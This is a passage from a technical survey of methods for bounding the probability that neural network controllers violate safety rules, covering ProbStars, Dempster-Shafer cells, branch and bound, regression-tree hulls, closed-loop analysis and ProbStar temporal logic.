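ProbStars divide the inputs into pieces on which the network is affine, but the Gaussian masses of these pieces have no closed-form formula. Most rival methods instead divide the input space into boxes, whose masses follow from the product formula, even though the network isn't affine on a box. For each box, they enclose the network's outputs in a set and compare it with the unsafe region, using the same rule that gave the lower and upper probabilities for the triangle relaxation. Boxes whose enclosure lies only partly in the unsafe region are undecided, and their total mass is the gap between the two bounds.

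### Weighted cells and zonotopes

Goubault and Putot start from Dempster-Shafer theory, which describes an uncertain quantity by a list of weighted sets. Each weight gives the probability of its set, but not how that probability is distributed within the set. The user cuts the range of each input into intervals of known probability, and every combination of intervals, one per input, forms a cell. Because the inputs are independent, a cell's weight is the product of its interval probabilities. Each cell then passes through the network as a single zonotope, without splitting.

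Suppose both inputs of the two-input network are uniform on their ranges, and each range is divided into ten equal intervals. An output of at least 2 requires a ≥ 1. The two intervals of a between 1.2 and 2 lie entirely above 1, and the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 contains 1. The violation probability is therefore between 0.2 and 0.3, and the program returns these bounds. With 1,000 intervals per input, the bounds tighten to 0.25 and 0.251, but the number of cells rises from a hundred to a million.

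The method needs the zonotopes to give tight bounds. A simpler version carries weighted intervals from neuron to neuron instead. With Gaussian inputs and 1,000 intervals per input, it bounds the violation probability only between 0.003 and 0.182, whereas the zonotope version gives 0.066 to 0.067. Increasing the number of intervals from 100 to 1,000 lowers the upper bound only from 0.186 to 0.182. Like the boxes of interval analysis, the separate intervals don't record how p and q are related.

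The weights come from one-dimensional distribution functions and the zonotopes enclose every possible output, so the bounds are guaranteed apart from rounding error. The inputs must be bounded and independent, but they needn't be Gaussian. Their distributions needn't be known precisely either, because the method accepts a p-box, a pair of curves that enclose the unknown cumulative distribution function.

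The number of cells is the product of the interval counts for all the inputs, so the user has to limit how finely each input is divided. For rule P2 on ACAS Xu, Goubault and Putot chose 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals by hand, which makes 600,000 cells. The bearing (80) and the relative heading (50) get the most intervals. On network 1-6 they also tried an automatic refinement, which stops once the gap is below 0.05. It produced a similar division (5, 81, 38, 5 and 5), but took 112 seconds instead of 46 and gave an upper bound of 0.0276 instead of 0.0200.

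### Inputs with unknown dependence

Dropping the independence assumption altogether raised the upper bound on the violation probability from 0.2 to 0.59 in one run of the simpler interval version on the two-input network. The June 2026 successor method by Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues lets the user specify partial knowledge about the dependence.

It describes dependence with a copula, a function that joins the distributions of single variables into a joint distribution. C(u, v) is the probability that one variable lies in the lowest fraction u of its distribution while the other lies in the lowest fraction v of its own. Take the cell in which both inputs are in their top 10%. Its probability is

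1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + C(0.9, 0.9).

Independence means C(0.9, 0.9) = 0.81, so the cell has probability 0.01. If nothing is known about the dependence, C(0.9, 0.9) can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, and the cell's probability anywhere from 0 to 0.1. An imprecise copula sets lower and upper limits on C, so it can express anything between these two cases. The weights of the intervals for each input can also be ranges, such as 0.08 to 0.12. Lists of intervals with such weights are the "interval belief structures" in the paper's title.

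The method carries the intervals and the limits on the copula through each layer. An affine step creates a new interval for every combination of incoming ones. A ReLU can send several intervals to zero. The method merges these into one interval that contains zero, which keeps the bounds valid but loses detail. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that the final bounds hold for every distribution compatible with the stated information.

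The amount of computation grows exponentially with both the width of the layers and the number of intervals. In an ACAS Xu network with only two intervals per input, each neuron in the first layer would have 2⁵ = 32 intervals. A neuron in the second layer sums the outputs of 50 such neurons, so it could have 32⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁵ intervals before any merging. The paper leaves an implementation to future work and reports no benchmark results.

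### Refining the undecided boxes

A fixed grid wastes cells on regions that a single large box could settle. Branch and bound starts with one box and splits only those it can't decide. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of the undecided boxes with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each with CROWN, a method that replaces every ReLU with a straight line above and a straight line below and works backwards to linear bounds in terms of the input.
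3. Add the mass of boxes that certainly satisfy the property to the lower bound on its probability, and subtract the mass of boxes that certainly violate it from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes in two.

The bounds are valid after every round, so the user can stop at any time. The input space can also be unbounded, in which case the algorithm cuts a coordinate at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the outermost boxes hold almost no probability. Unlike ProbStars, it therefore leaves no fixed share of the Gaussian outside the analysis. An extra linear layer in front of the network can turn independent Gaussian variables into correlated inputs.

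Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are sound and that the gap between them tends to zero, provided an output falls exactly on the safety boundary with probability zero. The convergence proof requires that every side of a box eventually gets split, which happens if the algorithm always halves the longest side. In their experiments, they instead choose the cut they estimate will tighten the output bounds most. This rule works better in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it. They also don't account for floating-point errors in adding up the probabilities.

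The gap closes slowly because the undecided boxes lie along the safety boundary. In d dimensions, the number of boxes of side h needed to cover it grows like 1/h^(d−1), while their total volume shrinks like h. Halving the gap therefore takes about 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, or 16 times as many with five inputs and 256 times as many with nine.

The published figures for rule P2 roughly follow this pattern. They assume uniform inputs and cover different networks from the ProbStar results, so they aren't comparable with the Gaussian figures. For network 4-3, the violation probability lies between 0.61% and 2.26% after one minute and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. Sixty times as much computation thus narrows the gap by a factor of 2.6, close to the 2.8 that the scaling rule predicts. The gap also narrows by a factor of 2.6 for network 5-8, but by more than 7 for network 4-9. An older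 exact method, ProVe_SLR, took almost nine hours to compute a probability of 1.43% for network 4-3. Boetius and colleagues used an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics card.

### Splitting neurons only as far as necessary

Yes-or-no verifiers often split on neurons rather than inputs, which works better when there are many inputs. Boetius and colleagues call this a promising direction for probabilities too, but point out that the resulting regions aren't boxes and take a lot of computation to integrate over. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons to bound the probability.

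Their method checks whether a property holds with at least a given probability η, which is 0.95 in their experiments. It first computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output over the whole input set. Each bound is a linear function of the input, so the probability that it is positive is the Gaussian mass of a half-space. If these probabilities aren't enough to decide whether the property holds with probability at least η, the method splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and recomputes the linear bounds for both. It always continues with the branch that has the largest gap between its lower and upper probability bounds.

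On the two-input network, the triangle relaxation gives an initial upper bound of 0.929 on the violation probability. Splitting on neuron p lowers it to about 0.32. The linear upper bound on the output is 1.5a − 0.5b + 1.5 where p is active and (a + b + 3)/2 where p is inactive. To show only that the violation probability is below 0.5, BaB-prob could stop after this one split, while the exact ProbStar analysis always makes all three. If BaB-prob continues until no neuron in a branch can change sign, its two bounds coincide and the branch is the same polytope that a ProbStar analysis would produce. Because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons, the method always terminates with an answer.

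BaB-prob therefore has the same integration problem. Its branches are polytopes, and the program estimates each branch's probability mass from 100,000 random samples. Wang and Tsiotras prove soundness for exact masses, but the implementation gives only a statistical confidence. By their formula, an error about the 0.95 threshold is practically impossible when a single branch has an estimated probability of 0.96, but at 0.951 the confidence is only about 66%. The program keeps running until the confidence reaches 99.99% or time runs out, and it reached this level in over 99.5% of the cases it solved. 100,000 samples are adequate for a threshold of 95%, but they can't measure a violation probability of 10⁻⁵, because on average only one sample would be a violation.

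The number of inputs largely determines which kind of splitting works better. Within two minutes per problem, input splitting solved 92% of the five-input ACAS Xu problems and BaB-prob solved 48%. On handwritten digits with 784 inputs and a network of six hidden layers with 256 neurons each, BaB-prob solved every problem and input splitting solved 23%. The problems involve small Gaussian disturbances around given inputs and have yes-or-no answers, so these results can't be compared with the ProbStar bounds for P2.

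Wang and Tsiotras also tested a 2019 method by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas that works without splitting. It takes an ellipsoid that contains the input with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and looks for an ellipsoid that encloses all the corresponding outputs. It replaces the activation functions with quadratic constraints, so the search becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. With a 99% input ellipsoid, the violation probability is at most 1% if the output ellipsoid doesn't overlap the unsafe region. This guarantee is sound but can be very loose. In tests on two tiny architectures, the method certified none of the 49 true properties. It ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem and out of memory on every handwritten-digit problem.

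### Boxes fitted to the safety boundary

Li and colleagues return to boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and try to choose better cuts. Their method selects the undecided box with the largest probability, draws random inputs from it and runs them through the network. If it finds both safe and unsafe outputs, it keeps mostly samples close to the safety boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a model that repeatedly divides a region at a threshold on one coordinate so that the samples in each part have similar values. The tree's leaves are the new boxes, and CROWN checks each one.

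The samples only help choose where to cut. CROWN and the product formula determine the bounds, so an unlucky sample can widen the gap but can't make the bounds wrong. The rule for choosing cuts favours long sides as well as similar samples, because linear bounds tend to be poor on elongated boxes. On the rocket lander, the average gap was about 0.25 with this rule, compared with about 0.92 when always halving the longest side. Sampling treats the network as a black box, and CROWN handles curved activation functions, so the method also works for tanh networks.

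A theorem in the paper guarantees a gap below any chosen ε if the algorithm runs until the total mass of the undecided boxes is less than ε. In the experiments, however, the algorithm stops as soon as no single undecided box has a mass above ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, thousands of undecided boxes can remain, with a total mass of several percent.

Li and colleagues also ran a basic branch and bound, which timed out after two hours on all nine P2 networks. This result understates the method, because they always halved the longest side of the box, which is not the rule Boetius and colleagues prefer, and they list no bounds for these runs, even though branch and bound has valid bounds whenever it is stopped. They do list bounds for nine tanh networks trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks. Most of those runs used the full 30 minutes and left gaps of up to 0.23 between the bounds, compared with at most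 0.078 for the regression trees.

### Do the gaps include the mass outside the box?

For five inputs under the usual convention, 0.0134 of the Gaussian's probability lies outside the box. Li and colleagues don't say how they treat this portion. They suggest using a bounded set that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the probability, which could reduce the gap almost to zero.

But all 18 gaps they report for their own method on the ReLU and tanh versions of ACAS Xu almost certainly include the outside mass, which is about 0.0134. The two smallest gaps, on the tanh versions of networks 3-1 and 4-1, are 0.0135 and 0.0136, and the best branch-and-bound run stops at 0.0155. Several runs would be unlikely to end just above 0.0134 if the outside mass weren't included. For the lander, the outside mass is about 0.024 and the smallest gap is 0.079, so the figures can't confirm that the gaps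 there include it.

Goubault and Putot omit the probability mass outside the box from their ACAS Xu results, as their value of 1 for rules P3 and P4 shows. Their Gaussian run on the two-input network must treat this mass differently, because it gives a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the event p − q ≤ −2. That event requires b ≥ 1, so it has probability zero inside the box. The cells in that run apparently extend beyond the box.

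### Results on ACAS Xu

The hull method puts the safe probability for network 1-6 between 0.9847 and 1, so the violation probability is at most 0.0153. Subtracting the probability mass outside the box leaves a violation probability between 0 and 0.0019 inside it. The table converts the other hull results in the same way. Violations are common in networks 2-2 and 3-1, where exact ProbStar gives violation probabilities of 0.0354 and 0.0445.

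| P2 on network | Dempster-Shafer cells | Regression-tree hulls | Filtered ProbStars, p_f = 10⁻⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1-6 | 0 to 0.0200 (46 s) | 0 to 0.0019 (47 s) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0528 (207 s) |
| 2-2 | 0.0042 to 0.0809 (48 s) | 0.0084 to 0.0625 (241 s) | 0.0195 to 0.0940 (299 s) |
| 3-1 | 0.0165 to 0.0879 (44 s) | 0.0279 to 0.0633 (190 s) | 0.0305 to 0.0726 (203 s) |

On all nine P2 networks, the filtered ProbStars give the highest lower bound, and the hulls give a lower upper bound than the ProbStars. The ProbStar lower bound is higher because each kept branch contributes its whole violating part, including any slanted faces, whereas a box counts only if all of it violates the rule. The ProbStar upper bound is higher because it includes all the discarded mass. Since the bounds concern the same probability, one can combine the ProbStar lower bound with the hull upper bound. For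 network 3-1 this gives 0.0305 to 0.0633, provided the ProbStar integrals are accurate.

The Dempster-Shafer cells are the fastest method on networks 2-2 and 3-1, but they give the widest intervals. Their running time hardly varies between networks because the number of cells is fixed in advance.

The times come from three different computers. Goubault and Putot copied the ProbStar times from the 2023 paper, where they were measured on a slightly faster machine with up to eight cores. When they repeated a few of those runs on their own machine, ProbStars took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as published with four or eight cores, and 7 to 10 times as long with one. The cells' speed advantage is therefore larger than the table shows. Li and colleagues ran their method on a powerful graphics card and ProbStars on a server processor, because the ProbStar software can't use a graphics card. On that server,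 ProbStars took 316 seconds for network 1-6. Because the cells and the hulls ran on different hardware, their near tie at 46 and 47 seconds is little evidence that the methods are equally fast.

Tuning also affects the hull results. Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on rule P2 and network 1-6, then used the best one for all nine networks. Network 1-6 was therefore used for both tuning and testing, and it has by far the best result. Without parallel computing, the hull method is 23 times as fast as ProbStars on network 1-6, but only 2 to 8 times as fast on the other eight. Network 5-3 has far fewer violations and was the quickest for the exact ProbStar analysis, yet its hull gap inside the box is 0.0132, seven times the gap for 1-6. Networks 2-2 and 3-1 are probably a better guide to how the method would perform on a new network.

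### Results on the rocket lander

The lander has nine inputs, so dividing the input space should be much harder. The Dempster-Shafer method nevertheless gives the tightest upper bounds:

| Query | Upper bound, Dempster-Shafer cells | Gap, regression-tree hulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network 0, first tilting rule | 0.0339 (78 s) | 0.652 (34 s) |
| Network 0, second tilting rule | 0.0135 (84 s) | 0.265 (24 s) |
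| Network 1, first tilting rule | 0.0199 (81 s) | 0.231 (19 s) |
| Network 1, second tilting rule | 0.00055 (69 s) | 0.079 (13 s) |

The lower bounds from the cells are zero in all four cases, so the gap between the bounds equals the upper bound. These upper bounds are 2 to 29 times lower than those from ProbStars with p_f = 10⁻⁵, and the runs were 6 to 26 times faster.

The hull gaps are 12 to 140 times as wide as those from the cells, partly because Li and colleagues stopped refining boxes at a probability of 10⁻³ here rather than 10⁻⁵. At the same threshold, ProbStars did worse than the hulls in every case, with gaps of 0.36 to 0.83. Li and colleagues didn't test the Dempster-Shafer method. Its 1.8 million cells depend on a division chosen by hand, with many cuts for some inputs and none for others. (The published list has eleven numbers for a network with nine inputs, so two must be redundant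 or a mistake.) The hull settings were also tuned on a test case, through a search over 300 combinations on network 1 and the first rule.

### Gaussian inputs, guarantees and rare violations

The case against ProbStars is that they handle only Gaussian inputs and piecewise linear networks, and that their probabilities are estimates without a guarantee.

The shared benchmarks all use Gaussian inputs, so they can't show how much ProbStars' restriction to Gaussians matters. It is a disadvantage compared with the Dempster-Shafer method and branch and bound, which accept many other distributions, but not compared with the method of Li and colleagues, which also assumes Gaussian inputs. Unlike the Dempster-Shafer method, ProbStars can handle correlated Gaussians directly.

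ProbStars can handle only some kinds of network, though Li and colleagues overstate the restriction when they write that ProbStars work only for ReLU. In their tanh experiments, the hull method bounded the safe probability of all nine networks to within 0.078, in 1 to 22 minutes. The probabilistic analysis in StarV can't process any of these networks.

The intervals from the cells and the hulls provide a check on the exact ProbStar values, which lack a guarantee. All 18 intervals for P2 contain the exact ProbStar value from 2023. This also suggests that Li and colleagues used the correct definition of P2 in their code, despite the slip in their text. But the check isn't very sensitive. Even the narrowest interval, 0 to 0.0019 for network 1-6, has an upper end a hundred times the exact value, so it is too wide to show which of the conflicting ProbStar and sampling values is right. A guaranteed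 method contradicts only one exact value, the 2023 figure for P3.

ProbStars keep every branch, so they can reveal violations too rare for the other methods to detect. The Dempster-Shafer cells give a lower bound of zero for three of the nine P2 networks and for all four lander queries, although the exact analysis finds violations in two of those four. The hulls give a lower bound of zero for networks 1-6 and 5-3. On network 5-3, the exact violation probability is 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, while an average Dempster-Shafer cell holds 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, over 900 times as much, so hardly any cell could fit inside the violating region.

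More computation would not easily fix this. If the scaling rule for five inputs held, reducing the hull gap on network 1-6 from 0.0019 to 10⁻⁵ would take about a billion times as many boxes.

The linear programs in the exact analysis show that violating inputs exist on network 1-6, but an ordinary yes-or-no verifier could also show this. ProbStar adds the probability of a violation, and its published figures for that probability disagree with each other and with sampling.

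The choice of method therefore depends on the tolerance. Either the cells or the hulls can guarantee in under a minute that violations on network 1-6 have a probability of at most 2%, whereas the filtered ProbStar bound of 0.0528 is too high. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the bounds from the cells and the hulls are also far too high. The remaining options are the exact ProbStar analysis, whose integrals would need an independent check, and ten million random samples, which take a few minutes on a network this small and give a confidence interval.

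## Closed-loop systems with a neural network controller

The ACAS Xu and rocket lander rules each concern a single decision by the network. In operation, a controller decides again and again, and each command changes the state on which it bases the next one. Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In the simplest model, time advances in fixed steps and the plant is linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with u(t) = f(x(t)).

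Here x(t) is the plant's state, u(t) is the network's command, and A and B are fixed matrices. The initial state x(0) is random. For every step t up to a horizon T, the analysis computes P( x(t) ∈ U ), where U is now an unsafe region of states.

*Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) studies a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance to the obstacle and its speed v. In each time step of 1/15 of a second, the distance falls by v/15 and the speed changes by u/15, where u is the acceleration. Both updates are linear, so they fit the equation above.

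### One step of the loop

Suppose a branch at time t contains the states x = c + Vα with Cα ≤ d. Passing it through the controller gives one or more output branches. On each of them the command is u = c_u + V_uα, subject to constraints C′α ≤ d′ that include the old ones and any added by the controller's ReLU splits. The α in this formula is the same α as in the state, so both can go straight into the plant equation:

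x(t+1) = A(c + Vα) + B(c_u + V_uα) = (Ac + Bc_u) + (AV + BV_u)α, where C′α ≤ d′.

The next state is again a ProbStar, with centre Ac + Bc_u, generator matrix AV + BV_u, and the same Gaussian on α. Tran and colleagues derived this step for ordinary stars. The proof that branch probabilities add up still holds because the plant only adds an affine map.

If α is the initial state, every later state on a branch is an affine function of α. The constraints define the set of initial states that follow that branch. The integrals therefore have the same dimension as the initial uncertainty, however long the run is.

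A run can be unsafe at several steps, so the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step is only an upper bound on the probability that the run is ever unsafe. The largest of these probabilities is a lower bound.

### Treating state and command as independent

A verifier could also compute the set of possible states and the set of possible commands separately, then add every Ax to every Bu. The result contains all the true next states, but also many computed from a state and a command the controller would never give in that state.

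For example, the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) has one state, and the controller u = −½ max(0, x) halves that state when it is positive and leaves it unchanged when it is negative. The initial state x(0) = α lies in [−1, 1], with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3. The ProbStar splits at zero. On the active branch, x(1) = α − α/2 = α/2, and on the inactive branch, x(1) = α, so the true range of x(1) is [−1, 0.5].

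If the state and the command are bounded separately, the state lies in [−1, 1] and the command in [−0.5, 0], so the next state lies in [−1.5, 1]. The upper limit stays at 1 because the calculation allows a state of 1 to be paired with the command for a negative state. After ten steps, the separate calculation gives [−6, 1], while the true range is [−1, 0.001].

Treating the command as independent of the state can also give wrong probabilities. The event x(1) > 1/3 requires x(0) > 2/3 and has probability 0.021. If the command had the correct distribution but were independent of x(0), the probability would be 0.12, almost six times as high.

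The braking system shows the same effect on a larger scale. Its controller outputs a braking force, and another network converts the force and the current speed into an acceleration. In Tran and colleagues' tests, stars preserved the relationship between force and speed for all 50 steps. Intervals and ordinary polyhedra lost it, and their reachable sets became too large to be useful after two steps.

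### Branches multiply over time

Running a controller with L hidden layers for T steps is like running one network with T × L hidden layers, with the plant's matrices between copies of the controller. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) build this unrolled network in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*. A controller with three hidden layers becomes a network of 159 layers over 53 steps, and another of the same depth becomes a network of 180 layers over 60 steps.

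Each branch at the end of one step enters the controller again and can split further, depending on the loop. In the example above, the states in one branch stay positive and those in the other stay negative, so the number of branches remains two after the first step.

A different controller for the same plant gives the opposite result. With p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x) and u = 1 − 3p − q, the next state is x(t+1) = 1 − 2|x(t)|. This function maps each half of [−1, 1] onto the whole interval, so every branch splits in two at every step. Two neurons therefore produce 2ᵀ branches after T steps, or about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps.

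The filtered analysis limits the number of branches, but the probability mass it discards accumulates over all T × L layers. In the doubling example with the same Gaussian and p_f = 10⁻⁵, the filter discards nothing at first. The discarded mass reaches 0.10 by step 16 and 0.27 by step 17. At step 18 every remaining branch falls below the threshold, so the probability bounds for any unsafe region become 0 and 0.997. To keep the total discarded mass below 0.01 over 50 steps, the filter would have to discard less than 0.0002 per step on average.

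Practical controllers are usually designed to bring the state towards a target, which should slow the growth. For the braking system, Tran and colleagues' exact star analysis took 12 seconds for five steps and 831 seconds for 50. Ten times as many steps took 67 times as long, far less than if the time had doubled at every step.

The growth also varies a lot across the initial set. Hashemi and colleagues split the initial square of their 180-layer problem into 25 smaller squares and analysed each exactly. The fastest analysis took 6 seconds and the slowest took 53 minutes. Splitting the initial set also works for ProbStars, because the probabilities of the pieces can be summed.

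Another remedy from yes-or-no verification doesn't work for probabilistic stars. After each step, Tran and colleagues can replace all the stars with the smallest box that contains them. This cut the 50-step braking analysis to 104 seconds and hardly enlarged the sets. But the box's new predicate variables have no Gaussian distribution, so we can no longer use them to calculate how likely each part of the box is.

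No method of this kind can remove the time limit altogether. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is undecidable whether such a loop ever reaches a given set, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every system. The controller's earlier commands affect the state it acts on, so the loop behaves like a recurrent network, which can simulate a simple computer.

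A yes-or-no proof for the first T steps extends to all later steps if every state at time T lies inside the initial set, because the same proof then covers the next T steps, and so on. This argument fails when the violation probability is positive, because the distribution over the set at time T is no longer the initial distribution.

### Fresh noise at every step

So far chance enters only once, at the start. Real plants also meet gusts, bumps and sensor errors along the way. The usual model adds a new Gaussian term at each step:

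x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + G z(t),

where the entries of z(t) are standard normal and independent of everything before, and G sets the size and direction of the noise.

A ProbStar can represent this by adding the entries of z(t) to α as predicate variables, the columns of G to the generator matrix, and a block for the new variables to the covariance matrix. The next controller step splits on α and z(t) together, because the noise has changed the state the controller receives.

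The difficulty is the number of variables. A 50-step run with four random initial values and one noise source ends with 54 variables, so every branch needs a 54-dimensional integral instead of a four-dimensional one. Genz's estimator can be unreliable even in 20 dimensions. The guarantees of minimax tilting don't cover problems with more constraints than variables, which a long run can easily produce.

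More variables also allow more branches. With four variables, a layer of 20 neurons can divide a branch into at most 6,196 pieces. With 20 or more, the limit is 2²⁰, about a million. This run reaches 20 variables after 16 steps.

Bounding the noise also involves a trade-off. If each noise variable is limited to ±3 standard deviations, as is usual, the analysis omits 13% of the probability when there are 50 variables. At ±5 standard deviations it omits about 0.003%, but more neurons split over the wider set.

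The braking plant has no noise term, and *StarV* doesn't describe one either, nor does Tran's work on temporal logic. The computed probability is therefore over initial states, each of which determines the whole run. This can make the later steps look too safe. For example, if a loop halves every deviation from its target at each step, the initial spread shrinks about a thousandfold in ten steps, but noise with standard deviation s at every step would keep the spread near 1.15s indefinitely.

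Other methods handle noise without tracking every variable. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) finds the reachable set of the system without noise and separately bounds the effect of the noise. This also works for nonlinear plants, but it produces a set that contains the state with a chosen probability, not the probability mass of each violating region.

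Yes-or-no verifiers use a range for the disturbance instead of a distribution. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the benchmarks of an annual competition for closed-loop tools. One benchmark, a simple car model, includes a disturbance of at most 10⁻⁴ in the acceleration, and the tools have to allow for any value in that range.

### Nonlinear plants

The one-step formula relies on the plant being affine. A plant with air drag is not affine, because drag grows with the square of the speed. If the speed is affine in α, the drag is quadratic in α, and so is the next state. When the controller takes that state as input, the boundary between a neuron's active and inactive regions is a curved surface that linear constraints Cα ≤ d cannot describe exactly.

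For ordinary stars, Tran and colleagues handle this with the reachability tool CORA. CORA divides each control period into small time steps, replaces the plant with a linear approximation on each step and encloses the error. The last enclosure, a zonotope and therefore also a star, is the controller's next input.

That is sound for yes-or-no questions, but the error variables have bounds and no distribution, like the β of the triangle relaxation. At best they would give lower and upper bounds on the probability, and the gap between the bounds would tend to grow with every step. *StarV* restricts its probabilistic analysis to linear plants. Replacing the plant with a ReLU network trained to imitate it would restore the piecewise affine structure, but the result would then hold for that network rather than the original plant.

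### Large linear systems without a network

With no network in the loop, the plant equation reduces to x(t+1) = Ax(t), and nothing ever splits. The state at time t is a single ProbStar with centre Aᵗc and generators AᵗV. Its violation probability is one Gaussian integral,

P( Cα ≤ d and HAᵗVα ≤ w − HAᵗc ),

and there is no discarded mass. The remaining difficulty is size. Models of buildings, circuits or flexible structures can have thousands of state variables.

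Liu (2024) applies ProbStars to closed-loop systems with a neural network controller in a master's thesis at the University of Nebraska, supervised by Hoang-Dung Tran. Liu computes the probability of a violation within a bounded time and approximates the reachable sets with Krylov subspace methods.

These methods help because discrete systems often come from sampling a continuous system, dx/dt = Mx, every Δt seconds, which gives A = exp(MΔt). In large models, most entries of M are zero, but A is usually dense. With 10,000 state variables, A has 100 million entries and takes up about 800 megabytes in double precision.

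The analysis uses only the matrix exponential's effect on the centre and on each generator, so the whole exponential need not be computed. For a generator v, a Krylov method builds the vectors v, Mv, M²v and so on, up to perhaps a few dozen, and makes them orthogonal. It then restricts M to the space they span, computes the exponential of the resulting small matrix and maps the result back to the original space. The Arnoldi iteration does this for any matrix, while the standard Lanczos iteration uses less memory by exploiting the symmetry of M.

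*StarV* combines a Krylov method for ProbStars with a projection of the state space. The projection saves memory because the safety check needs only the few quantities in Hx(t), not all 10,000 state variables. Tran and colleagues report verifying nine linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions, but they list no probabilities or running times for these systems.

The integrals stay small if only a few initial values are uncertain. But stopping the Krylov iteration early introduces a small error in the generators, which moves the faces of the violating polytope. A method would have to account for this shift to guarantee its bounds when violations are rare.

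### The adaptive cruise control benchmark

The main closed-loop test of ProbStars is a learning-based adaptive cruise control system, which appears in the ARCH competition. An "ego" car follows a lead car in the same lane. It should travel at a set speed of 30 metres per second but keep a safe distance. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car.

The cars don't respond to commands instantly. If a is a car's acceleration, v its speed and a_c the commanded acceleration, then

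da/dt = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v².

The acceleration approaches the command with a time constant of half a second, and the last term is air drag. In the definition by Sasaki and colleagues, both cars start without accelerating and the remaining values lie in these ranges:

| | Initial position (m) | Initial speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead car | 90 to 110 | 32 to 32.2 |
| Ego car | 10 to 11 | 30 to 30.2 |

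The lead driver then brakes with a constant command of −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 × v_ego.

At 30 metres per second, the safe distance is 52 metres. The safe-distance rule is linear in the state, so the unsafe region is a single half-space.

The controller is a ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons, trained to replace a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Its five inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The first two are constants and the others are linear functions of the state. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds, so the five seconds take 50 steps, which unroll into 250 hidden layers.

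The drag makes the plant slightly nonlinear. Hashemi and colleagues point out that setting the drag coefficient to zero makes it linear, and StarV's probabilistic analysis must also use some linear version. At these speeds, the drag moves each car by at most about half a metre in five seconds, and much of this cancels in the distance between the cars. The constant braking command only adds a constant to the centre at every step. A discrete analysis checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, and the distance can change by more than half a metre between checks if the cars' speeds differ by 7 metres per second.

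With the standard initial ranges, the rule is easy for the controller to satisfy. The cars start at least 79 metres apart. Over five seconds, the lead car slows to about 23 metres per second, and an ego car that held its speed would get about 11 metres closer. That leaves at least 67 metres, well above the safe distance of 52, so a violation requires the ego car to speed up. Tran and colleagues tested four controllers of different sizes in simulation and found violations only when the lead car started between 65 and 70 metres. The competition's definition gives only ranges for the four uncertain values, so anyone doing a probabilistic analysis has to choose a Gaussian for them.

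## Temporal logic over probabilistic stars

The safe-distance rule for the cruise control system is a condition on each time step by itself. Other requirements concern several steps together. A dip below the safe distance may be acceptable if the car corrects it within half a second, but the state at any one moment doesn't show how long the dip will last. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, and a popular choice is Signal Temporal Logic (STL). In discrete time, its two main operators are:

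- □[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every step from a to b steps from now.
- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one or more of those steps.

Standard Signal Temporal Logic (STL) cannot express uncertainty. *pacSTL* (2025) adds statistical guarantees to STL, while ProbStar Temporal Logic (ProbStarTL) computes the probability that a run satisfies a formula when the initial state is Gaussian. Hoang-Dung Tran and five co-workers introduced ProbStarTL in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Complex Behaviors of Learning-enabled Systems* (HSCC 2025).

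### A formula that doesn't match its description

Tran illustrates the logic with the two cars of the cruise control system. Write "close" for a distance at or below the safe distance, and "apart" for the opposite. The formula is

◇[0,T] ( close ∧ □[0,5] close ).

Tran describes it in words as the requirement that whenever the cars are too close, they stay too close for the next five steps. But "whenever" needs an "always" and an implication:

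□[0,T] ( close → □[0,5] close ).

The two formulas disagree on simple runs:

| Run | Tran's formula | Description in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cars are never too close | False | True |
| They are too close at a single step early in the run | False | False |
| They are too close for six steps early in the run, then apart | True | False |
| They are too close from some step before T until the end | True | True |

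The description is also stricter than it sounds. Each step where the cars are too close starts a new count of five, so once they get too close, they have to stay too close until the end of the run.

Tran's formula holds if the cars are too close for six consecutive steps, starting at step T or earlier. (The first "close" is redundant, because □[0,5] includes the current step.) This is the exact negation of a sensible requirement:

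□[0,T] ( close → ◇[0,5] apart ),

which means that whenever the cars get too close, they are apart again within five steps, or half a second. The probability of satisfying Tran's formula is therefore the probability of violating this recovery requirement, and a low value is good.

### From a formula to constraints on α

The closed-loop analysis gives each branch a sequence of ProbStars X₀, X₁, X₂, …, one per time step, which Tran and colleagues call a ProbStar trace. The state on the trace at step t is x(t) = c_t + V_t α, with the same α at every step.

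The basic formulas of ProbStarTL are linear inequalities pᵀx ≤ q, written μ. Larger formulas combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (○) and □. "Or" and ◇ follow from these, since φ ∨ ψ is ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) and ◇φ is ¬□¬φ. Each formula φ has a set S(φ, t), which contains the values of α for which φ holds at step t:

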